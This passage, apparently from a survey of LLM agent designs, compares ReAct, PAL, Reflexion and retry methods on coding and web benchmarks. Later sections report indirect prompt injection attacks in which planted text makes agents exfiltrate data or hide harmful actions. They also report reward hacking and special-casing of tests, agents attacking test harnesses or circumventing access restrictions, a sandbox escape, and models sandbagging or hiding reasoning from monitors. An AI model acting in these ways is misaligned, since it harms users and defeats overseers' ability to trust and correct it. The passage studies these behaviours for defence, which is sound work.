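| Retry with rising temperature | 93.2 | $2.45 |
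| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LDB, a debugger, starting from Reflexion's programs | 92.9 | $7.26 |
| LATS, a tree search that also uses reflections | 88.0 | $134.50 |

The retry method ran each program on the examples in the problem description. If the program failed any of them, the method sent GPT-4 the same prompt again. This helped even at temperature 0, because the model's output still varied slightly. Raising the temperature to as much as 0.5 over the five attempts helped a little more. The debugger matched these scores but cost almost three times as much.

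Reflexion cost twice as much as a single attempt and scored slightly lower, although their ranges over five runs overlap. The 91.0% in the Reflexion paper is just above the best of the five runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that Shinn and colleagues had left out three problems that had no example tests and had not reported the omission. This can't explain the whole difference, because the original score would still have been about 89% if the model had failed all three.

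The baseline changed much more. GPT-4 alone scored 80.1% in the Reflexion paper and 89.6% here, with a version from April 2024. But the newer version can't be the only reason Reflexion gained nothing, because Kapoor and colleagues also tested GPT-4 from June 2023, which scored 86.5% with one attempt and 80.2% with Reflexion. In Ozer and colleagues' rerun, however, Reflexion raised the score by almost eight points.

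The table doesn't isolate the effect of a reflection, because the evaluators differed. The retries relied on example tests from the problem descriptions, while Reflexion's code also has the model write its own tests, some of which may be wrong. The table does show that a complex agent needs to be compared with plain retries, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with them on HumanEval. Other errors had made the published gains look larger. The LDB paper gave GPT-4 alone a score of only 75.0%, and LATS had judged some programs on only part of the official tests, which added about three points to its score.

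Kapoor and colleagues note that reflection might still help on harder programming tasks than HumanEval's.

### Twelve models writing optimization software

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared reflection with regeneration on 81 harder tasks. In each, an agent had to write a program that solves an optimization problem, such as where to open warehouses or how to schedule shifts, by splitting it into parts with one of two methods. Benders decomposition uses a master problem to make the main decisions, such as which warehouses to open, and subproblems to calculate what those decisions would cost. Column generation uses a master problem to choose among a limited set of options and a subproblem to look for another option worth adding.

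The researchers tested 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each inside its developer's coding tool. A program passed if it met three criteria:

1. It ran without an error within 60 seconds.
2. Its solution was feasible, and a judge, GPT-6 Astra, read the code and agreed that it used the required method properly.
3. Its solution was within 1% of the best possible value.

Each model made a first attempt at each task, which both retry methods shared. With regeneration, every retry was a new session that contained only the original task. With reflection, the same model read the failed program, its output and the judge's reasons, then wrote advice. The next attempt received this advice and the old program. Both methods stopped at the first success or after ten attempts.

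The first attempt succeeded for 853 of the 972 pairs of model and task. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never failed, so they had nothing to reflect on. The table shows how many pairs the models solved as they made more attempts. The last two columns show how the results would have changed if the judge had tolerated unproved claims that a solution was optimal.

| Attempts allowed | Regeneration | Reflection | Regeneration, claims tolerated | Reflection, claims tolerated |
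|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853 | 853 | 875 | 875 |
| 2 | 920 | 947 | 943 | 951 |
| 3 | 936 | 963 | 953 | 963 |
| 10 | 963 | 970 | 965 | 970 |

Reflection succeeded on 117 of 176 retries (66%), and regeneration on 110 of 281 (39%). These percentages exaggerate the difference, because a task that regeneration can't solve keeps being retried and may add nine failures to the count. The first retry is a fairer comparison, since both methods started with the same 119 failed tasks. Reflection solved 94 of them (79%) and regeneration 67 (56%).

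This gap is large, about twice the margin of error if we treat the retries as independent. By the tenth attempt, reflection's lead had shrunk from 27 pairs to 7, so its main benefit was reaching a solution in fewer attempts.

### One model and one rule

Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 17 of the 27 pairs, mostly because of one habit. In one task, it had to cut 247 cm stock into the widths customers had ordered, using as few pieces of stock as possible. Its first program found a solution with 87 pieces, the true minimum, and labelled it "optimal". But the program had searched only the cutting patterns it had generated, so it had not ruled out that another pattern could save a piece.

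A proof needs two bounds. Let *z*\* be the true minimum, *z*(*K*) the best whole number of pieces using the set *K* of generated patterns, and *z*(LP) the best value over all patterns when the program may use fractions of a piece. Then

*z*(LP) ≤ *z*\* ≤ *z*(*K*)

If *z*(LP) were 86.3, for example, no solution could use fewer than 87 pieces, and a solution with 87 would be optimal. Claude Sonnet 5's program claimed its solution was optimal without making this comparison. The judge rejected it and explained why. The rule had been in the instructions from the start. In its reflection, the model wrote that the next program should use the label "feasible" unless the bounds proved the solution optimal. The new program gave the same 87 pieces, checked the bounds, and passed. With regeneration, the model repeated the unproved claim in all ten attempts.

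A model with a fixed habit doesn't make independent attempts, so sampling again may never help. This is where an explanation is most useful. After the judge had rejected a program's method, the next attempt satisfied the judge in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 with regeneration. (The 101 cases include repeated failures on the same tasks.)

The size of the benefit depends heavily on this rule. If the judge had tolerated unproved claims, reflection would have solved 76 of 97 failures on the first retry, compared with 68 for regeneration, a difference that chance could easily explain. A fixed reminder of the rule in every retry might have helped Claude Sonnet 5 as much as a reflection did, but the experiment didn't include one.

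Reflection was less successful when a program missed the 1% target. The reflecting model was told only that the value was not good enough and that it should try again, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases (39%). Without the matching rate for regeneration, this doesn't show whether the reflections helped. The results for GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly of this kind, suggest that reflections helped little at first. It solved 75 tasks with reflection and 76 without it within three attempts, and 80 with reflection and 77 without it within ten.

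### What the comparison leaves open

DecompGym gives reflection and plain retrying the same number of attempts, but not the same amount of compute. By the expected-cost rule, reflection's success on the first retry would justify using about 40% more compute per retry (94/67 = 1.40), or 12% more if the judge tolerated unproved claims (76/68 = 1.12). Nine of the 11 models with comparable records used more tokens in total with reflection. Claude Sonnet 5 used 27% more tokens with reflection but 11% less time, and solved 80 tasks instead of 79. GPT-6 Luna used more tokens and more time.

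Besides receiving advice, the reflecting agents could see the old program, while regeneration started from nothing. Their advice also drew on the judge's explanation. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the diagnosis came from GPT-6 Astra, which made no errors on these tasks, so Sonnet's success is weak evidence that a model can diagnose itself. Cheng and colleagues also ran each combination of model, task and retry method only once.

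*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tests a written lesson separately from the record it was drawn from. An agent tried to fix real bugs in Python projects. After a failure, it retried with no memory, with a transcript of the failed attempt, or with a lesson drawn from the same record. The plain retry fixed 29.8% of the 181 failures, at about two cents each. The transcript's estimated benefit was 9.4 points over all 75 tasks, but this could easily be chance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.24).

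### When a reflection narrows the search

Reflections can also do worse than retries by holding an agent to one explanation of its failure. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, gave Reflexion and a memory-free agent the same first attempt and up to five more. One benchmark was WebShop and the other was MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages. These are the percentages solved within six attempts:

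| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion helped two of the models on both benchmarks and slightly hurt the third. GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points on WebShop, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25 points. Shinn and colleagues had given up on WebShop after four trials without improvement, but this gain suggests that reflections can help some models there. The comparison again controls for the number of attempts but not for tokens.

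In one shopping task, the agent without memory tried a different product on its second attempt and succeeded. The Reflexion agent, which had its account of the first failure in memory, was still failing after six attempts. Bai and colleagues tested this effect by having an agent write reflections after every failure and varying how often it saw them. The agent used GPT-4o-mini and had six attempts at each of the 134 ALFWorld games. It solved 76.1% of the games when it always saw its reflections, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when each attempt had a 75% chance of including them.

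The gap between always and never showing the agent its reflections is two games, or 1.5 points. It was about 22 points in Shinn and colleagues' experiment, which used another model and up to 12 trials. On HotpotQA, the agent's score rose from 36% to 50% within five attempts without seeing any reflections, and to 49% with all of them. With reflections, it was ahead by one or two points on the second, third and fourth attempts, but not on the fifth.

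The difference on ALFWorld is small because the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 games that the other missed, but missed 13 that the other solved. Two runs of the same method would also differ on some games, so this doesn't prove that the reflections misled the agent in those 13. There is somewhat better evidence that showing reflections 75% of the time helps. Averaged over the attempts, the agent's success rate was 7.1 points higher on that schedule than when it never saw them, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.3 after adjusting for having picked the best schedule.

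Bai and colleagues then designed VEX², a method that keeps several explanations open. After a failure, a model lists possible approaches and divides the remaining attempts among them. When an agent had failed to buy the right foundation, the model assigned three of its five remaining attempts to another product, two to rechecking the options on the current one, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although both gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX were within the margin of error.

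### What the feedback has to contain

An agent needs a reliable signal that it has failed, or it will change correct answers. With that signal, the quality of the diagnosis makes a large difference. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people with programming experience to explain what was wrong with 40 faulty programs written by GPT-4, collecting two explanations for each program. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations of its own for each program, then generated 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of its own.

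When GPT-4 repaired programs using its own explanations of what was wrong, 33.3% of the repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% when it used human explanations. On competition problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. Since GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both cases, it could often fix a program that it couldn't diagnose. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People also sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

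Explanations from a stronger model had a similar effect. On APPS, GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's explanations than with its own, and better than when it wrote the same number of programs from scratch. This comparison equalizes the number of programs but not the cost, and an explanation from GPT-4 costs more than one from GPT-3.5. A user who can afford GPT-4 could also have it write the program.

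A useful lesson can also contain facts the agent has measured. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented with simulated physics puzzles and stored what they learned. One lesson about a catapult was to start from a drop height of −0.5, because a change of 0.25 moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. Lessons from easier puzzles raised success on the catapult from 11% to 44%. Plain retries with an 11% success rate tend to take many attempts, but the agents had also made many attempts on the easier puzzles.

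The same idea might help with the failures that reflection seldom repaired in DecompGym. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving the agent the bounds its own program has calculated, or the gap between them when the program stops. If the agent's best solution cost 105 and the bounds showed that no solution could cost less than 100, the agent could work out that the cost could fall by at most 5, without anyone supplying the correct answer.

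## When the feedback is hostile or the score can be gamed

An ordinary search engine or test suite misleads an agent only by accident. But an agent may also read text that someone wrote to take control of it, and an agent that keeps trying until an evaluator accepts its work may find a way to pass without doing the task.

### Instructions hidden in observations

A ReAct agent's observations enter the same context as the user's request, and nothing in the scheme stops the model from following instructions that appear in an observation. Training can teach a model to tell the two apart, but this only makes it less likely to follow such instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or file for an agent to read.

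Yao and colleagues warned that an agent connected to the web could look up private information or take harmful actions. They limited their own agents to Wikipedia and WebShop, where the agents could not edit pages or spend real money. The agents could still encounter hostile text, since almost anyone can edit Wikipedia.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such attacks worked on early agents. It combined each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review is an instruction to book an appointment. Some instructions told the agent to do immediate harm, such as unlocking a front door, and others told it to find private data and email it to the attacker. Each test started just after the agent had received the planted text.

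GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt carried out the attacker's instruction in 23.6% of cases, even though the prompt included a rule against harmful tool calls. Adding one fixed sentence to reinforce the attacker's instruction raised this to 47.0%. Stealing data took two steps, fetching the data and sending them to the attacker. Nearly all of GPT-4's resistance came at the first step. Once it had fetched the data, it sent them 97.7% of the time.

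A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to call tools obeyed in only 6.6% of cases, or 7.1% with the extra sentence. This suggests that training helps, but the two agents also formatted their tool calls differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether the position of the planted text matters. In 20 scenarios that each required three tools, GPT-4o-mini followed the planted text 12 times when it was in the first observation, 4 times in the second and twice in the third. Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first observation would have stopped two thirds of the successful attacks.

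But the agent often finished its task before it reached the later observations. It read the planted text in 18 runs when the text came first and in only 7 when it came second. When it did read the text, it obeyed at similar rates, in 12 of the 18 runs and 4 of the 7. An agent on a longer task would read the later observations too. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not obey the text in any position, partly because it made fewer tool calls.

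### How vulnerable are current agents?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final message. In one scenario, the agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attack made it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of the summary.

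Attack attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably do worse with a single attempt, but can make many.

Two developers have since published results for repeated attempts, using attacks collected by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which appeared two days apart in September. They give the chance, in percent, that at least one attack succeeds:

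| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5 |

The two companies used almost the same number of attacks, 1,804 and 1,810, but their safeguards differed, so their results are only roughly comparable. According to Anthropic, attack success rates for most models from other developers were between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 23.6% in 2024, because attacks are much more sophisticated now.

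The risk also depends on what the agent is doing. Fable 5.1's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and zero when it called other tools. VentureBeat reported a wider gap for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in one coding environment, but with a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

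A good score may also reflect a test that uses old attacks. The Decoder reported that when Opus 5 came out, its attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model on a version with 670 more attacks. Other test conditions had also changed, but Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

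### Defences and their costs

Developers now train models to resist injections. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to find injections that work, then trains the model against them. In its internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of injections and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Training adds little overhead each time the agent runs, but no developer has brought the failure rate to zero on every kind of task. Attacks can also carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others.

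A second defence is to check text and actions outside the model. Anthropic inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier can block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. These checks sometimes stop legitimate work, and they use more computation. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use takes significant compute.

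Asking the user to approve important actions can also limit the damage. In OpenAI's tests of office tasks with ambiguous instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases, and a policy on when to ask for approval reduced this to 7.4%. The drop was smaller for Astra, from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests mostly measured the agent's own carelessness, but the same policy could catch a payment that an attacker had requested. Asking for approval takes up the user's time, and it works only if the user reads the request before approving it.

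Dziemian and colleagues argue for building systems in which untrusted text can't control what the agent does next. This would give stronger protection than training, but it conflicts with ReAct's main purpose. An agent that fixed all its actions in advance would be safer, but it would have failed the question about the Colorado orogeny, where an observation led to the right search. A compromise is to let observations influence actions that seem harmless, such as searches, but not payments or messages. Even a search can leak private data if the agent puts it in the query.

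Reflexion could also carry a planted instruction past the reset between trials. If the agent repeats the instruction in its reflection, the instruction will enter the next trial's context.

### PAL runs code that nobody has reviewed

PAL avoids injection through observations when it runs once, because the model finishes writing before the program starts. If the program downloaded a web page containing a hidden instruction, the model would never read it. An instruction hidden in the question could still affect the program. PAL loses this protection if users return the program's output to the model to fix errors.

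PAL's main risk is that the interpreter runs whatever code the model writes, so a faulty program might delete files or send data over the network. Shinn and colleagues advise running generated code in an isolated environment because nothing validates it first, and the same advice applies to PAL.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can use, but it can have flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, exploit such a flaw to read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

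### Raising the score without improving the work

Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers know it best from reinforcement learning, where training changes the model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found that it can also happen without changing the weights. They call this in-context reward hacking.

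In one experiment, one copy of a model edited a college application essay, and another copy scored it out of ten and suggested improvements. The two copies repeated this for five rounds, starting from 23 essays written by people. Three human raters then scored each version by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier drafts.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell towards the end. When the same model scored each essay without the preceding conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the judge wasn't simply generous to all essays. The gap appeared when the editor and the judge had access to the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When either had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human ratings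 of its essays improved in the later rounds.

Both the judge's scores and the human ratings for GPT-3.5's grammar and punctuation kept rising, but the human ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. Pan and colleagues suggest that the editor and judge, being the same model, misjudge writing in the same way, so the edits move the essay towards something both overrate. Ozer and colleagues worried about the same weakness when one model acts and reflects, but in their examples the outside evaluator still rejected the wrong answers. Here, the faulty judge is the evaluator, so it can score a failure as an improvement.

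Raising a score can also worsen something the score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues mention related work in which a model rewrote tweets to increase engagement and made them more toxic.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* tested a loop closer to Reflexion's. In earlier work, researchers trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable scores, and the models went on to alter checklists and even the code that calculated their reward. In the new experiments, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini sometimes gamed their tasks without that training, by reflecting on their attempts and trying again.

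### Gaming the tests

In programming, the simplest way to game a test is to store its answer. Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the vowels in a word. Error messages have revealed two tests, one expecting 0 for "rhythm" and the other expecting 2 for "apple". This function passes both:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    answers = {"rhythm": 0, "apple": 2}
    return answers.get(word, 0)
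```

It returns 0 for "banana", which has three vowels. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. An agent that can edit the test file could also change the expected answers or delete the tests.

Special-casing is different from the accidental errors in self-written tests that may have lowered Reflexion's score on MBPP. Correcting a mistaken test would solve that problem, but an agent that special-cases can store the corrected answer too. A better safeguard is to judge the final program with tests that the agent can neither read nor change.

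*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this kind of check to agents that repeatedly revise code to improve a measured result. The study covers three frontier models and thousands of trajectories in which agents tried to improve algorithms and code for graphics processors. It identifies reward hacking as a central failure of these agents, because they can improve a quick measurement while the code gets no better, or even gets worse, under realistic conditions. For example, a program might run faster on the input sizes in its tests but more slowly on all others.

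OpenAI measured how often its models would take a forbidden shortcut on very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The researchers put a second, easier-to-reach flag in the software that ran the test, although attacking that software was not part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the test software in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

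OpenAI developed this test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on similar problems. The company chose problems especially likely to elicit cheating and turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the 55.4% figure does not estimate how often Sol cheats in ordinary work. OpenAI notes that Astra's zero is also limited evidence, because the test covers only two planted targets.

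Retrying can be risky even when there is no score to game. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent ran into a restriction, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. A Reflexion agent might be especially prone to this, since its prompt calls for a new plan after every failure, and a refusal of permission can look like any other failure.

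### Can people check an agent by reading its thoughts?

Yao and colleagues argue that people can read a ReAct agent's thoughts to understand why it acted, and can easily tell which facts it looked up and which it supplied itself. Shinn and colleagues hope that reflections will make agents easier to interpret and diagnose than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

The claim about facts is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the thoughts reflect the model's actual reasoning. The observations come from the tool, and the actions record what the agent did. In the question about two board games, a reader can see that the search for *About Time* returned nothing, so the model itself must have supplied the 2013 film.

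Thoughts are less reliable as explanations. Kim and colleagues could shift an agent's action probabilities by giving it a different thought, so thoughts do influence actions. But an action can have causes that don't appear in the thoughts, and it can contradict the thoughts, just as the agent in the lamp game ignored the advice in its own reflection.

Agents can also give a false account of what they have done. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final message hid the attack from the user in about 53% of the cases where it had taken the harmful action, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The attackers were trying to make the models hide the attack, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They also cover only the final message, not the reasoning before it. The record of tool calls would still have shown the harmful action, but Dziemian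 and colleagues think such records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

The newest models' reasoning may reveal less than that of earlier models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and completing secret side tasks. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These tests measure what a model can hide when told to, not how often its ordinary reasoning omits the real cause of an action.

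A written trace can expose faults even if it is incomplete. Yao and colleagues read chain-of-thought traces and found how often they contained invented facts. An invented date is wrong whether or not it determined the answer. OpenAI read a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in the ExploitGym test and found that 43% of runs included speculation about other agents and whether the model could contact them, which its actions alone might not have revealed.

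But the absence of a warning sign is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs and its reasoning reveals this in 60 of them. Even a perfect reader of that reasoning would miss the other 40. If a newer model misbehaved just as often but revealed it in only 20 runs, the same reader would find a third as many problems and might conclude that the newer model was safer.

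In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, so some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. This doubt applies less to the ExploitGym result, because there OpenAI counted actions, specifically attacks on the planted flag.

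## The three schemes compared on one problem

Suppose someone asks how many minutes it takes to walk the full length of the Corvane Bridge and back at 80 metres a minute. The bridge and the attempts below are invented. An encyclopedia page gives the bridge a main span of 640 metres and a total length of 1,240 metres, so the correct answer is 2 × 1,240 / 80 = 31 minutes.

### Three constructed attempts

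A ReAct agent could solve the problem in two steps:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the length of the bridge. | Search for "Corvane Bridge" | The bridge has a main span of 640 metres and a total length of 1,240 metres. |
| 2 | There and back is 2,480 metres, and 2,480 / 80 = 31. | Finish with 31 | – |

This could go wrong if the agent searched for "Corvane" and got a page about the town that mentions the bridge but not its length. The model might then write that the bridge is 1,400 metres long and answer 35, since nothing in the context would contradict it.

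PAL has no search, so the model has to supply the length itself. It might write:

```python
bridge_length = 1400   # metres
walking_speed = 80     # metres per minute
answer = 2 * bridge_length / walking_speed
print(answer)
```

The program prints 35.0. The formula and the division are both right, but the model assumed the wrong length.

For Reflexion, suppose a ReAct agent makes the attempts. On the first trial it finds the right page but uses the main span, so it calculates 2 × 640 / 80 and answers 16. The evaluator compares this with the stored answer and reports a failure. A useful reflection would be to use the total length next time. But the model might write that it made an arithmetic mistake and should divide more carefully. On the second trial, the agent finds the same page, uses 640, checks the division and answers 16 again.

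The table sets out the differences, using the original versions of the schemes.

| Scheme | What comes back to the model | When | Who or what writes it | How long it lasts | What decides that the task is done | Error that goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | An observation | After each action | The tool or environment | Until the attempt ends | The model, by submitting an answer, or the game | A false thought that no observation contradicts |
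| PAL | Nothing; the program's output is the answer | – | – | – | The program finishes running | A program that runs but has a wrong fact or formula |
| Reflexion | A verdict and a reflection | After each failed trial | The evaluator writes the verdict and the model writes the reflection | Up to three more trials | The evaluator | A wrong verdict, or a reflection that blames the wrong step |

The last column matters when choosing a remedy. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that each method controls only part of the problem-solving process, and that a method should help most when it targets the kind of error that caused the failure. They offer this as a hypothesis, but the bridge problem fits it. Voting over many PAL programs wouldn't correct a wrong length that most of them share, and a better calculator wouldn't help the agent that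 used the main span.

None of the three schemes checks whether the model has understood the request. *Clarify Before Executing* (2026) tested ReAct and Reflexion on coding requests that left out information or contained mistakes. The paper reports that the ReAct agent had an added action for asking the user questions but often went ahead without using it. The Reflexion agent detected a problem only after its code had failed.

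### One scheme inside another

The schemes work at different levels, so a developer can put one inside another. PAL sets the form of the model's reasoning, ReAct adds information between steps, and Reflexion adds it between attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes ReAct as mainly a way of prompting and Reflexion as an agent algorithm with its own memory.

The Reflexion agent in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) is a ReAct agent with a list of lessons added to its prompt. The list holds a fixed number of lessons, such as five, each usually 20 words or fewer. A ReAct agent can also use PAL as a tool. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave a ReAct agent several tools, including a calculator that used a language model to write and run a program.

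With all three schemes combined, the agent would look up the bridge, send the calculation to a program and submit an answer, then write a reflection if the evaluator rejected it. The search makes an invented length less likely, and the program does the arithmetic. Neither corrects the mistake of using the main span, so that mistake would reach the evaluator. If the agent got back only a number, it also couldn't see a wrong assumption in the program.

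More levels don't always give better answers. On 1,000 GSM8K questions, Xu and colleagues' ReAct agent scored 62.0% with GPT-3.5 and three tools, including the calculator. The same model scored 67.4% with a chain of thought and no tools. On a set of trivia questions, the ReAct agent scored 59.4%, while the model scored 80.6% when it answered directly.

### Self-Debugging and CodeAct

Two early designs combined PAL's programs with ReAct's repeated feedback. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, April 2023) introduced the first, Self-Debugging. The model wrote a program, read the result of running it, explained the code line by line, and revised it. It could do this up to ten times, but most successful repairs took three rounds or fewer. Unlike Reflexion, Self-Debugging kept no separate memory of lessons.

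For each MBPP problem, the model could see one of the three unit tests, and the other two stayed hidden until the final check. GPT-4's first programs scored 72.8%. Feedback on only whether the program was right or wrong raised the score to 78.8%, which was most of the gain. Including the details of the failed test raised it to 80.6%, and adding the line-by-line explanation gave 80.4%.

Of the MBPP programs that GPT-4 repaired, 69% had run without crashing but produced the wrong output. PAL would have accepted programs like these. The unit test caught them because it contained the expected output, which someone asking about the bridge wouldn't have. When Chen and colleagues didn't let GPT-4 run the tests, its score rose only to 76.4% at best.

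Codex did slightly better by writing ten programs than by debugging one. When it wrote a single program and debugged it, it scored at most 70.8%. When it wrote ten, discarded those that failed the visible test, and took the most common result among the rest, it scored 72.2% without any debugging. Debugging the chosen program as well raised the score to 75.6%.

CodeAct went further by making every action a program. The agent writes Python instead of choosing a fixed command such as *Search*, and receives the output as an observation. The program can call several tools, store their results and repeat a step in a loop. If the question were about 30 bridges, one program could look them all up and do the calculations.

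*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared actions written in Python with actions written as plain text commands or in JSON, a standard format for structured data. On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, the best GPT-4 model succeeded in 74.4% with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with Python and 7.7 with text. Chance would not easily explain the gap of about 17 tasks between Python and text.

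The same model did worse with Python when each task needed only one tool call, scoring 76.7% compared with 82.7% for JSON. This suggests that Python helped because it could combine calls, rather than because it was easier for the model to write. Weaker models benefited less, and Claude Instant did worse with Python on the harder tasks, succeeding in 20.7% of them compared with 31.7% with JSON.

The harder tasks also came with oracle feedback. An agent could submit an answer, learn that it was wrong, and continue for up to ten turns. All three formats had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates are probably higher than they would be in real use.

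### Agents that write code and keep notes

Many current agents combine parts of all three schemes. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces a line of work from PAL through CodeAct to OpenHands, a platform for coding agents that uses CodeAct's format. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) discusses ReAct and CodeAct as background to its experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name). It also mentions SWE-agent, which showed that the commands and feedback an agent gets for editing and running files can substantially affect its performance.

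*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the same shift from fixed commands to code. It also describes a shift from keeping memory only in the context to storing it between tasks, which Reflexion does not do.

The agents that Chandra and colleagues tested on physics puzzles show how much stored notes can add to a ReAct loop. After each batch of attempts, a model compared the successes with the failures and updated a list of strategies and common mistakes. The researchers then froze the list and tested the agents on new versions of the same puzzles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Chandra and colleagues report these results:

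| Puzzle | ReAct, solved (%) | With notes, solved (%) | ReAct, average turns | With notes, average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catapult | 11 | 82.7 | 23.1 | 12.5 |
| Pass the parcel | 20 | 96 | 18.7 | 5.8 |

In one catapult puzzle, the agent had to drop a ball so that the catapult would throw another ball to position 3.50. It started from the drop height in its notes, −0.5, and the thrown ball landed at 4.78. It then tried 0, and the thrown ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. The notes contained a warning that small steps don't work when the landing point jumps like this, and advice to try the midpoint. At the midpoint, −0.25, the thrown ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough.

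The agent needed both the notes and new feedback. Its average solve rate over the two puzzles was 19% with the notes but no feedback, or 45% if it also reasoned for longer. Learning only whether each attempt had succeeded raised the rate to 90%, and full access to the simulation tools gave 91%. Once the agent had good notes, binary feedback therefore worked almost as well as full tool access.

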